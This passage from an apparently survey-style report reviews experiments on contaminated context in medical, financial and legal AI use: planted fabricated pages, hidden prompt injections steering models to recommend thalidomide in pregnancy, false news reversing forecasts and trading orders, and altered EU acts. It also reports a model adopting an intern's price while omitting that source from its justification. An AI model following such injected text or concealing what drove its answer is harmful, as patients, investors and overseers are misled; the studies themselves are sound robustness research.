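Reviewers rated 34 of the 89 answers (38.2%) as seriously dangerous. This figure doesn't measure the risk of asking one of these models a medical question, because 75 of the answers were wrong, a much higher share than the same models' attack success rates would produce. Two people rated the answers to 64 of the questions, and the 38.2% figure uses the more cautious rating. If both reviewers had to call an answer seriously dangerous, the share would drop to 20.2%.

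MedMisBench also compares questions containing false sentences only with questions that have no added text. Without a condition that adds a harmless sentence, it can't show how often answers change merely because text was added. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested for such changes in diagnosis. Models changed some of their diagnoses when the researchers repeated evidence, paraphrased it or added irrelevant text. A tool for organising the evidence cut these changes by 74% to 96%. The high uptake in MedMisBench suggests that the content of the false sentences explains most of the switched answers, but probably not all.

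A language model wrote the false sentences, and real misinformation may read differently. Using a different model to write them made little difference, however. When GPT-5.4 rewrote the sentences for 600 questions, the attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro was 63.0%, compared with 63.8% for the originals. Newer models have since replaced all of the main ones tested, so a rate from early 2026 may not apply to an assistant that a hospital buys today.

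### Whole documents and search results

A search tool supplies pages of text, which can contain long arguments for a conclusion. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested how whole documents affect answers to 49 questions about whether a treatment works. Of these, 22 were about COVID-19 and 27 were about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The questions came with real web pages that human assessors had already rated as helpful or harmful. The team added false pages that a language model had written, some by rewording harmful pages and others from scratch.

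The table gives the percentage of the general health questions, worded neutrally, that each of six models answered correctly when given a single document. The last column covers false pages that the language model wrote from scratch.

| Model and release date | No document | Helpful page | Harmful web page | Fabricated page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 4.4 |
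| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025) | 63.0 | 92.6 | 33.7 | 1.3 |
| Phi-4 (December 2024) | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 0.4 |

The fabricated pages were much more effective at misleading the models than the harmful pages that people had written. The models did much better on questions about COVID-19, where GPT-5 still answered 31.1% correctly with a fabricated page and 80.2% with a harmful web page. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder against pandemic misinformation. If so, tests on famous topics are a poor guide to how well models resist misinformation on obscure ones.

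Adding a helpful page to the false one partly restored accuracy. When the user's wording already leaned towards the truth, GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% of general health questions correctly with only a fabricated page. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% if the helpful page came first and 45.0% if it came second. The order made little difference, and the model was still wrong more than half the time. In larger sets of ten passages, accuracy depended on the mix of helpful and misleading ones. GPT-4.1 was usually at or near 100% with eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, but its accuracy fell to a few per cent in several tests when those numbers were reversed.

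Amirshahi and colleagues also let a ranking program choose the ten passages. Generated pages supplied 92% of the passages it chose for COVID-19 questions and 94% for general health questions, and GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of the neutrally worded general health questions correctly. This result overstates the effect a planted page would have in an ordinary collection, because the team had created six generated pages for every helpful one. Generated pages made up about 78% of the documents before the ranking began.

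The user's wording also affected accuracy. Without any document, GPT-4.1 answered 88.9% of the general health questions correctly when they were worded neutrally and 66.7% when the user assumed the wrong answer, for example by reporting that a doctor had recommended a useless treatment. *Cancer-Myth* tests whether models correct the false assumptions in 585 cancer questions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) each did so at most 43% of the time. Patients' claims did little damage in MedMisBench, but there the model only had to pick an answer from a list. *Cancer-Myth* is a harder test, and closer to what a worried patient needs, because the model has to tell the patient that the premise is wrong.

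### A distracting sentence beside good evidence

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, studied a milder kind of contamination. They gave 200 written radiology questions, under six conditions, to 34 models that a hospital could run on its own computers. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.

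| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident and risky errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

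One distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third, or roughly two more per model on 200 questions. A hospital that monitored only accuracy could easily miss this increase.

MedMisBench found much greater damage from a single sentence, probably because that sentence was the only evidence supplied, whereas the radiology test placed it beside a correct explanation. The radiology sentence was also milder, since it was only distracting or partly conflicting and did not always argue for a particular wrong answer. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote their explanations, so no real search system could be expected to reach the 94.1%.

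Retrieval from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, achieved much less. Multi-step retrieval, in which a system searches and reasons repeatedly before writing a report for the model, was more accurate than ordinary retrieval but produced more confident, risky errors. Filling the context with as much text as possible improved accuracy by half a point and raised the average response time from 18 to 27 seconds. All of this material came from a reputable source, so results can be poor even when no one has planted anything in the context.

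A doctor could not rely on the model's confidence to spot errors. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently the model chose the same option when asked a question repeatedly. With the distracting sentence present, average confidence was 98.3% for correct answers and 88.3% for high-risk errors. When eight of the models answered each question several times and the majority answer counted, no rate changed by more than one point.

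Wind and colleagues also found that the deployment condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model's family (such as Llama or Qwen) explained 8%. This comparison favours the deployment condition, because two of the six conditions contained an explanation by someone who knew the answer. It still suggests that a hospital may gain more from improving its documents than from switching to another model of similar quality.

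### Tampering with a patient's conversation

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between a patient and a model in 12 situations, including diabetes, a severe cough and nausea in pregnancy. In half of the conversations, software added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some instructions used details of the patient's case to make an unsuitable product sound sensible, while others supplied invented research or guidelines in favour of a dangerous drug.

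Three small commercial models each went through every situation three times with the manipulation and three times without it, for 216 conversations in total. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations, compared with 4 of the 108 without manipulation. GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (February 2025) each gave unsafe advice in all 36 of their manipulated conversations. Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) did so in 30 of its 36, but it refused every time to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

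The patient later asked about safety and then for follow-up advice. The last reply still contained the unsafe recommendation in 75 of the 108 manipulated conversations (31 of 36 with Gemini, 30 of 36 with GPT-4o-mini and 14 of 36 with Claude). Follow-up questions therefore gave only limited protection.

Of the 102 failures, 45 were recommendations of red ginseng, a herbal supplement. Recommending it could delay proper treatment in situations that included cancer and rectal bleeding, but it is much less dangerous than recommending thalidomide in pregnancy. The paper's breakdown by severity is inconsistent. It lists five extremely harmful situations, which should produce 45 manipulated conversations, but reports results for 36.

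In October 2025 the team ran a follow-up on the companies' leading models, using only the thalidomide case. This time the software added hidden instructions to the first message, as a malicious browser extension might. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) did so in four of five. None of the 15 runs without manipulation did. These results show that leading models of the time could give advice this dangerous, but 15 runs of one case cannot show how often models give such advice on medical questions in general.

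In both experiments, the hidden text arrived in the patient's own message, not in a retrieved document. Models are supposed to follow their users' instructions, so the same text might have less effect in a hospital document, though it might have more if the model treated the document as an official source. The attacker must also be able to alter messages between the patient and the model, and software with that access could often change the reply on the screen too. No clinicians supervised the conversations in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and newer models have since replaced all six models.

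### Faithfulness to evidence and patient safety

A model clearly should not recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman, but it would be wrong to reject every document that recommends the drug, because doctors use it to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. To judge such a document, the model must know about the patient as well as the drug. Developers want models to report the evidence and avoid dangerous advice, and in medicine these aims can conflict.

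Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, created an extreme version of this conflict. They started with 203 questions comparing treatments and the clinical trial reports needed to answer them. They then replaced the real treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as heroin, leaving the rest of the reports unchanged. They gave the resulting 809 altered records to nine models released between July 2024 and November 2025, including GPT-5-mini (August 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025).

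Each model could answer that an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or that the effect was uncertain. The models often chose "uncertain" for the altered treatments when they had no trial reports, but with the reports they answered much as they had for the real treatment, whatever the replacement was. Instructions to be sceptical had a modest effect, and the gap in "uncertain" answers between altered and real treatments stayed below 13 percentage points for every model. Larger models and those with medical training did no better.

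For toxic substances with trial reports attached, the reasoning traces in up to 80% of responses gave no sign that the model had detected anything odd. In a few traces, the model noticed the problem and explained it away, in one case by supposing that "SIM card" might mean some flat material that the body could absorb. Linzmayer and Elhadad examine more systematically whether an answer reveals the influence of such attached material.

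Mo and colleagues examined the internal representations of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B (September 2024), as it read trial reports altered to replace the medicine with a toaster. After about six mentions, the model's representation of "toaster" resembled that of a real treatment. Inserting the word into unrelated medical sentences did not have the same effect. The model seems to have started with the ordinary meaning of the word and lost it as the evidence accumulated.

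These results do not prove that the models were wrong, because the questions ask what "these studies" show, and a model that reports the studies' findings has done what it was asked. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general rule for when a model should reject its evidence. Their more convincing criticism is that the models almost never added a warning. A doctor given a trial report on heroin as a routine treatment could summarise its figures and still say that something was badly wrong with the document.

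The team tried having another model flag implausible evidence and, separately, having the model answer from its own knowledge before reading the reports. These simple remedies made two small models slightly more aware of the problem, but the models still tended to follow the evidence. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) similarly concludes that no fixed strategy is safe with both clean and poisoned evidence.

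The figures from Amirshahi and colleagues give a rough idea of how much bad evidence a system can tolerate. Suppose every question comes with one document, which is either helpful or fabricated. On the general health questions, GPT-5 scored 98.7% with a helpful page, 2.6% with a fabricated one and 81.6% with none. If a share p of the documents is fabricated, its expected accuracy is

98.7 × (1 − p) + 2.6 × p

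This falls below 81.6% when p is more than about 18%. When p is lower, the model is right more often with documents than without them. For GPT-4.1, which answered more questions correctly without documents, the threshold is about 10%. Both thresholds are imprecise because the scores without documents rest on only 27 questions.

The calculation also assumes that every wrong answer is equally bad and that false documents are spread evenly across questions. An attacker would concentrate them, as in the drug-interaction example, so p could be close to 100% for questions about one drug and zero for the rest. A hospital could then measure a real improvement in average accuracy after adding documents and still give dangerous answers to patients who ask about that drug.

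## Experiments with financial forecasts, trading and pricing

Planted news moved markets long before traders used language models. On 23 April 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136 billion in value within three minutes.

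Forecasters and investors now use language models to read the news. False or slanted text may change a model's analysis, such as how favourably it rates a company's accounts, or a decision, such as whether to sell, and it may lose somebody money. Because nobody knows next week's share price and a new product has no single correct price, most of the financial experiments measure how far an answer moves from the one given without the tainted text, though an answer that moves is not necessarily worse.

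### One false article in a forecasting system

An AI forecasting system searches the news and estimates, for example, a share's return over the next five days. In November 2026, Zhang and Stadie tested such systems in *One Fabrication Is Enough*. They used 183 questions about stocks and 308 about sports, politics and economic releases from prediction markets, where people bet on the outcomes of real events. For each question, another language model wrote one false article about an invented event that pointed to a particular answer. The articles contained no instructions, and those about stocks gave no price or forecast, so the forecasting model had to draw the conclusion itself.

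The researchers first put the article above four genuine passages in the text a model read. They counted reversals, meaning forecasts that switched from the opposite direction to the article's. Reversals differ from the attack success rate used in the medical tests because the original forecast may itself have been wrong.

| Model | Stock forecasts reversed | Prediction-market forecasts reversed |
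|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | Not tested |

Some reversals happen by chance. Without a false article, 17% of stock forecasts reversed on a second run, and about 5% of prediction-market forecasts reversed. The article reversed 88% of forecasts about politics but only 51% of those about sports.

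The stock figures are probably a little high because Zhang and Stadie removed unconvincing stock articles, keeping only those that moved a separate screening model in the intended direction. They did not filter the prediction-market articles this way, although a model did check those for direction and strength.

Adding any new article can change a forecast, so the researchers also tried a genuine one that the system had not retrieved. It changed 22% of stock decisions (up, down or no clear call), compared with 64% for the false article. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of falsehood, because the false article also addressed the exact question and reported something dramatic. A true article of that kind might have moved the forecast just as far, which would have been the right response to real news.

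### Whether genuine news corrected the forecast

The four genuine passages did not prevent the reversals. On 41 stock questions, Zhang and Stadie also placed another genuine article beside the false one. Forecasts followed the false article in 87% of cases, compared with 86% without the extra article. Real news seldom directly contradicts an invented event, because nobody has reason to deny an event that was never reported.

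A second false article arguing for the opposite direction had a larger effect, cutting the share of forecasts that agreed with the first article to 44%. The two conflicting articles did not make the models cautious, since only 31% of these forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 68% without any false article. The models noted the conflict in 83% of their written explanations, but none of the 614 explanations expressed doubt about the direction.

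The models could not reliably identify the invented event either. When researchers had them judge one passage at a time, the models classified 98% of the false articles and 46% of the genuine ones as fabricated. Both kinds described events after the models' training, so the models had nothing to check them against.

### Whether a search found the article

In a second test, Zhang and Stadie added the article to a stored collection of about 3,000 to 4,500 news passages and let each system search as usual. Four of the five systems that searched for a single set of passages retrieved the article in 2% to 4% of runs. The fifth, which matched passages by both wording and meaning, retrieved it in 15%.

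That fifth system reversed 76% of opposing forecasts when it found the article and 20% when it did not. If finding the article caused the whole difference, planting it raised the reversal rate by about 8 percentage points (15% of the 56-point gap). That is far below the 82% pooled result for three of the models when the researchers forced the article into the context.

Larger systems were much more likely to find the false article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading designs from their published descriptions. In the AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. xAI's Grok system averages eight forecasts. On 60 stock questions, the two systems found the article in 88% and 90% of runs, because their many differently worded searches covered what one search missed. They also read more genuine text. On the three smaller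 models, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of the stock forecasts that opposed the article when it appeared in the search results, compared with 80% for a single search. On Grok 4.20 it reversed 96%, so the extra reading gave almost no protection there.

These search rates may not hold on the open web, which has far more competing text than a few thousand passages. Zhang and Stadie did not test a live system because that would have meant publishing false financial news.

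### Average accuracy and the attacker's guess

In the forced test, stock forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time without the false article and 52% with it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% when the article happened to point the right way, but fell from 50% to 15% when it pointed the wrong way. These effects largely cancelled out because the invented stories were right about half the time. A bank that monitored only its average accuracy would not notice that somebody else was choosing the direction of its forecasts.

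The clean forecasts were no better than a coin toss, so there was little skill to lose on these questions. The same pattern appeared on a separate set of questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, where clean accuracy was 55%. Accuracy fell by 25 points when the article was wrong and rose by 29 when the article was right. The effect weakened over time, with 72% of opposing forecasts reversing at seven days and 54% at thirty.

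### False news and orders to buy or sell

Unlike a forecasting system, a trading agent places orders based on its interpretation of the information it receives. In October 2026, Wang and Saxena tested a simple agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini and covered 15 US stocks. They gave it real price data and news, and added false reports, vague claims about market mood, selective evidence, invented technical indicators or apparent agreement among several sources.

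An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares at all, in either direction. By this measure, false or slanted information succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text that tried to override the agent's instructions. Under its trading policy, the agent was supposed to act on news, so a false report fitted its task, unlike a command to abandon it. False reports of specific events succeeded most often, at 79%.

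Invented indicators changed 91% of the agent's decisions when it was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy. In those cases, its real price data already supported a purchase, which weighed against the invented indicators.

Rerunning the agent 150 times without false content changed no decisions, which rules out random variation. But the study, like MedMisBench, didn't test whether adding harmless text would also change decisions. In a separate test with invented events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the event suggested, which suggests that the content was the main cause, not the mere presence of extra text.

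Claimed provenance mattered here too. Two false reports changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every repetition. When the researchers removed the claimed source from one report but left the event unchanged, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. They tested this on only one stock, in five runs.

GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. How researchers present the false text can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when a label marked the false text as adversarial, but it did so 46% of the time when the text appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the news. Every test gave the agent the false text, so these rates don't measure how often a public post would reach a real agent.

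### What the changed orders cost

Wang and Saxena then replayed two months of real prices for six of the stocks. The agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. The table gives the difference in the account's final value when false reports continued throughout the period.

| Stock | False good news | False bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
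| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

False good news left the account richer on average because it led the agent to buy stocks that mostly later rose. Micron accounts for much of that gain, and without it the average falls to $590. False bad news cost money mainly by keeping the agent out of rising stocks. The results could easily have gone the other way in a falling market.

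Continuing false good news also made the account riskier, deepening its largest fall from a peak by about 8 percentage points on average. A single false report made little difference to the final balance, adding an average of $30 when the news was good and $125 when it was bad. But each false report of good news led the agent to place orders worth about $16,000 of its $20,000, so whoever wrote the report had a good deal of control over the account whether or not the owner lost money.

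### Four hundred agents in a simulated market

The replay assumed that the agent's orders had no effect on prices, which is reasonable for one small account but not for many agents selling together. Wang and Saxena studied the second case in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026).

Wang and Saxena began by reviewing 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes both recording where a news item came from and comparing it with other sources before acting. None describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven designs have public code, and none of that code enforces a limit on losses or holdings outside the model. The code doesn't place orders either, so a firm using one of these designs would have to write that part itself and could add limits then. The ratings involve judgement, and the rating based on the paper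 matched the one based on the code in 39 of 63 cases.

They then gave three models a position in a stock and showed them a false headline. All three sold everything, and did so again after reading a fake press release from 2000 that cost Emulex, a US technology company, $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes.

The next experiment simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions as the models. One false headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. In another test without false news, the agents sold when prices fell, which deepened a crash the size of the one in May 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. The trading pause that US exchanges apply when a large stock moves too fast did not start in any of 300 runs with the false headline. Automatic halts and fixed loss limits outside the model prevented both effects.

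The simulation uses decisions from actual models, an existing trading rule and a crash of historical size, but its agents are less realistic as a group. Every agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within the same decision cycle. Real customers own different stocks, write different instructions and run their agents at different times. These differences also mean that some people are buying when others want to sell.

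The importance of 400 agents depends on how much they hold compared with everyone else in the market. If 400 agents each placed an order of $16,000, as in the October study, the total would be $6.4 million. That is small compared with a day's trading in Apple, but it could matter a great deal in a little-known stock or within a few seconds. Robinhood, a retail broker, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. If all of them placed orders of that size in one stock and in the same direction, the total would be $2.4 billion, but nothing suggests that they would act so uniformly.

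With automated trading, an order may go out before anyone reads the news. This matters more than any gain in speed, since the earlier hoaxes took effect in 16 minutes and three minutes. A person might look for a second source for a shocking report, or might be asleep when it appears. The 2013 hoax also needed a trusted account, while an agent may act on any text in its feed. When many agents use the same models and the same news, one false report can produce the same mistake in many trading accounts.

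### The same filing read in different roles

An assistant's judgement can also shift when every statement in its context is true. Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, using 3,575 annual and quarterly reports that S&P 500 companies had filed with the SEC, the US market regulator. They gave twelve open-weight models passages from each report and asked for two scores between −1 (very negative) and +1 (very positive). One was a neutral reading of the evidence, which the instructions said must not depend on the user. The other could reflect the user's preferences.

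The researchers then gave the model a role, such as a cautious risk manager or a short seller, who profits when a share price falls. They counted any movement in the neutral score as an unwanted effect. They used three versions of the test to separate the role's effect on the search from its effect on the reading. The last column gives the results for one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in the short seller role.

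| Version | Passages | Where the outlook appears | Shift in the neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role affects the search | Can differ by role | The assistant's role | 0.23 |
| Neutral search | Identical | The assistant's role | 0.20 |
| User profile | Identical | A note about the user | 0.05 |

Across the twelve models, the average shift in the first version was 0.20. When every role received identical passages, 69% of the effect remained, so most of it came from how the models read the evidence. For the short seller's outlook, moving the preference from the assistant's role to a note about the user cut the remaining shift by 51% to 87%, depending on the model.

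Some of this shift comes from the model following conflicting instructions. In the short-seller role, the model was told to look for hidden liabilities and doubt management, while the general instructions called for a neutral score. The result still matters for a bank that gives customers a supposedly neutral rating, especially if the bank has given the assistant a persona or let it save notes about the customer. Those notes might not come from the customer if someone else has managed to write to the assistant's memory.

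In one example, the shift changed the model's recommendation based on a Coca-Cola report from October 2023. The report contained good news, including $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, and bad news, including a tax dispute that could cost billions. Given the same passages, the model recommended buying when its role was an investor looking for long-term growth and selling when its role was a short seller. It recommended holding when it had no special role, and also when the same outlooks appeared as notes about the user.

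The researchers chose this report because the gap between those two roles was the largest in the sample. The report is also less typical than the paper suggests. The gap in the neutral score was 1.20 when the roles affected the search and 0.50 with identical passages, so only 42% of the disagreement came from reading, which the paper describes as the larger part.

These results don't show which score was right. Companies in the top fifth by neutral score beat those in the bottom fifth by about 3 percentage points over the following year, so the scores seem to contain some useful information. But the reports date from 2013 to 2024, and the models may have learned in training how some of the companies fared. Hiding the company names barely changed the effect of the role.

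In DeepSeek-V3.1, the shift that remained after the move to a user profile was two to four times as large for smaller companies as for the biggest ones. The smaller companies' reports may be less familiar to the model or follow a less standard form. Asaad and colleagues also tested the model on other kinds of document and found that, with identical passages, the median shift was 0.14 for the financial reports, 0.11 for summaries of medical trials and 0.01 for court opinions. The court test asked whether an opinion's reasoning supported its own conclusion, which leaves little room for disagreement, so the low figure is weak evidence about legal work in general.

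### A suggested price in the prompt

A single suggested number can also shift a model's answer towards it. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked two small models to set the launch price of a premium T-shirt and collected about 350,000 recommendations. The prompt gave the cost of making the shirt, the target profit margin and competitors' prices. When the prompt didn't suggest a price, the median recommendation was $65 from Claude Haiku 4.5 and $58 from GPT-5.4 Mini.

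In one version, the prompt also said that somebody had suggested a price, and the researchers measured the average change in the recommendation. In another, the model first gave its own price. The researchers then asked if it was sure, repeated the suggested price up to five times and counted how often the model adopted that exact price.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude: average change | Claude: adopted after challenges | GPT: average change | GPT: adopted after challenges |
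|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 13% | −$5.26 | 0% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | 100% | +$11.42 | 68% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | 99% | +$17.76 | 11% |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 83% | +$12.74 | 0% |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0% | +$5.55 | 0% |

Both models gave less weight to suggestions that made no commercial sense. GPT-5.4 Mini's price shifted more than Claude's when the suggested figure was in the original prompt, but Claude gave in far more often after repeated challenges. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48, then switched to $160 as soon as the researchers told it that an intern had suggested that price. Its new justification cited the fabric, the certification and the profit margin but not the intern, so a manager who saw only the final answer would have no sign of where the price came from.

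The named source also mattered, although nothing in the prompt backed it up. When the suggestion was $52, Claude lowered its price by $7.92 on average if the prompt attributed the figure to the consulting firm McKinsey, and by $2.66 if it attributed it to an intern. GPT-5.4 Mini was less predictable. When told that an intern had suggested $58, its usual price, it raised its average recommendation by about $6 to roughly $63, which a simple pull towards the suggested number cannot explain.

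The experiment tested two small models on one product. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it from the main analysis because its answers were unstable and it responded little to the suggestions. The main results therefore include only models that showed the effect, and other models may not show it.

### From a changed answer to a loss of money

The five studies stop at different points between reading a text and losing money.

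| Study | Main thing measured | Evidence about money |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Stadie | Changed forecast | Checks the direction against real outcomes |
| Wang and Saxena, October | Changed order | Replays two months of prices for six stocks |
| Wang and Saxena, September | Sale of a whole position | Simulates a fall in the share price |
| Asaad and colleagues | Changed analysis | Compares later returns of high- and low-scored companies |
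| Cohen and Hage-Youssef | Changed price recommendation | None |

The rates in different rows are not interchangeable. An 82% reversal rate does not mean that 82% of investors would lose money, because some would never receive the article, some would ignore the forecast and others would profit by luck. The recommendations to buy and to sell Coca-Cola came from the same evidence, and which one was costly depended on how the share price moved afterward.

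The pricing experiment has a similar gap, since it contains no information about how many shirts would sell at each price. A price of $160 looks too high, but only sales data could confirm that. The $10 suggestion can be judged from costs alone. Each shirt costs $12 to make at launch, so the company would lose at least $2 on every sale, before the $25 to $40 it expects to spend on winning each customer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given those costs and still adopted the $10 price in 13% of the conversations.

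## Experiments with legal questions

To judge a legal answer, someone has to establish which law bound a particular court on a particular date and whether that law supports the answer, whereas a financial forecast can be checked against later prices. A decision of the highest court outweighs one from a lower court, and a dissenting opinion binds nobody, although it appears in the same document as the majority's. The law also changes, so a passage that is authentic and accurately quoted may not be the law that applies to the case.

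Many documents in a case file come from people whose job is to persuade. A brief that leads with its best cases and plays down the others is ordinary advocacy. Misstating what a case decided is improper, and hiding an instruction to the other side's AI assistant can bring sanctions. An assistant that ignored every slanted document would miss most of the file.

There is much less experimental evidence for law than for medicine. The main study that alters legal documents uses multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote. Most other legal experiments test related problems, such as outdated statutes or claims that the cited case does not support. They are still relevant to contamination, because a legal collection can contain these errors even if no one has attacked it.

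### Altered EU legislation

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) built 1,127 questions from 880 pairs of European Union legal acts from 1953 to 2025. In each pair, one act affects the other, and each question is about the consequences in a particular situation. One question concerns fishing on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the catch rules for saithe but left herring under an older regulation, so the right answer is a different regulation for each fish.

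Seven models answered the questions under three conditions: without documents, with the two acts, and with altered versions of the acts. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the right answer, wrote the altered versions. It changed dates, the scope of a rule or the way one provision affected another, or it added background that encouraged a wrong reading. Its instructions barred it from stating the wrong answer outright. In the fishing example, the altered text implied that one set of rules covered every species. The prompt warned the seven models that details in the documents might be incomplete or misleading.

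The last column gives their accuracy on medical exam questions with similarly altered passages. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Legal, no documents | Legal, correct acts | Legal, altered acts | Medical, altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
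| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

The altered acts pushed six of the seven models below 25%, the score expected from random guessing on these four-option questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer 70.5% of the questions from memory. With the altered acts, it got at least 80% of those questions wrong, even if all its remaining correct answers came from that group. In a separate test, GPT-OSS 20B scored only 35.7% when a fifth of the text was altered.

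The relation between the two acts also mattered. These figures are averages of the seven models' scores.

| Relation between the acts | Correct acts | Altered acts |
|---|---|---|
| One extends the other's application | 85% | 37% |
| One makes the other obsolete | 88% | 23% |
| One corrects an error in the other | 84% | 18% |
| One expressly repeals the other | 82% | 14% |
| One adds provisions that complete the other | 86% | 13% |
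| One repeals the other by implication | 85% | 13% |
| One extends the other's period of validity | 91% | 12% |

An express repeal gave almost no more protection than an implied one. Questions about validity went from the easiest to the hardest, perhaps because the answer often depends on a single date.

The figures reported by Molfetta and colleagues only partly support their conclusions that models are more fragile in law than in medicine and that larger models yield more to altered text. Four of the seven models did worse on the altered medical passages than on the altered acts. The comparison is also partly between familiar and obscure material, because the medical questions came from a licensing exam, while the legal ones asked about matters such as which regulation governed herring in 1983. On the altered acts, the larger GPT-OSS model scored almost the same as the smaller one, and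 the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one. Llama held up best but benefited least from the correct acts.

A more basic objection is that the low scores are weak evidence about the models' legal reasoning, because a careful lawyer whose only copy of an act had been altered would also get the answer wrong. Unlike a lawyer, the models could not check the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of legislation. The team also audited a sample of 100 questions, using three other language models as reviewers rather than lawyers.

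### Genuine statutes and borrowed opinions

A genuine statute that doesn't fit the facts seems to reduce accuracy less than a doctored one. In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models, all now old, the facts of 3,323 Chinese criminal cases and four possible charges for each. They then added the statute for a similar but wrong crime. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.4% for Farui, Alibaba's legal model, and from 67.9% to 47.1% for a version of Llama 3. The facts still pointed to the right charge, so the models could use them to reject the wrong statute.

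An unsupported opinion did more harm to Farui. Its accuracy fell to 74.3% when the prompt included a pupil's opinion that the defendant was guilty of the wrong crime, to 66.0% when the opinion came from a lawyer, and to 55.5% when it came from a judge. The other four models' accuracy also fell more with the legal professionals' opinions than with the pupil's. Some deference to a judge is reasonable, so the larger drops are not all error, but deferring to a pupil is harder to justify.

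### Law that has changed

Outdated law is probably the most common accidental contaminant in legal work. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that has since changed. Among Supreme Court decisions, 67.1% do.

A model can get a legal question wrong because it was given a newer version of the statute than the one that applies. In a 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. When given the amended section, a model answered that the sister could collect, but it reached the court's answer when given the section in force at the time.

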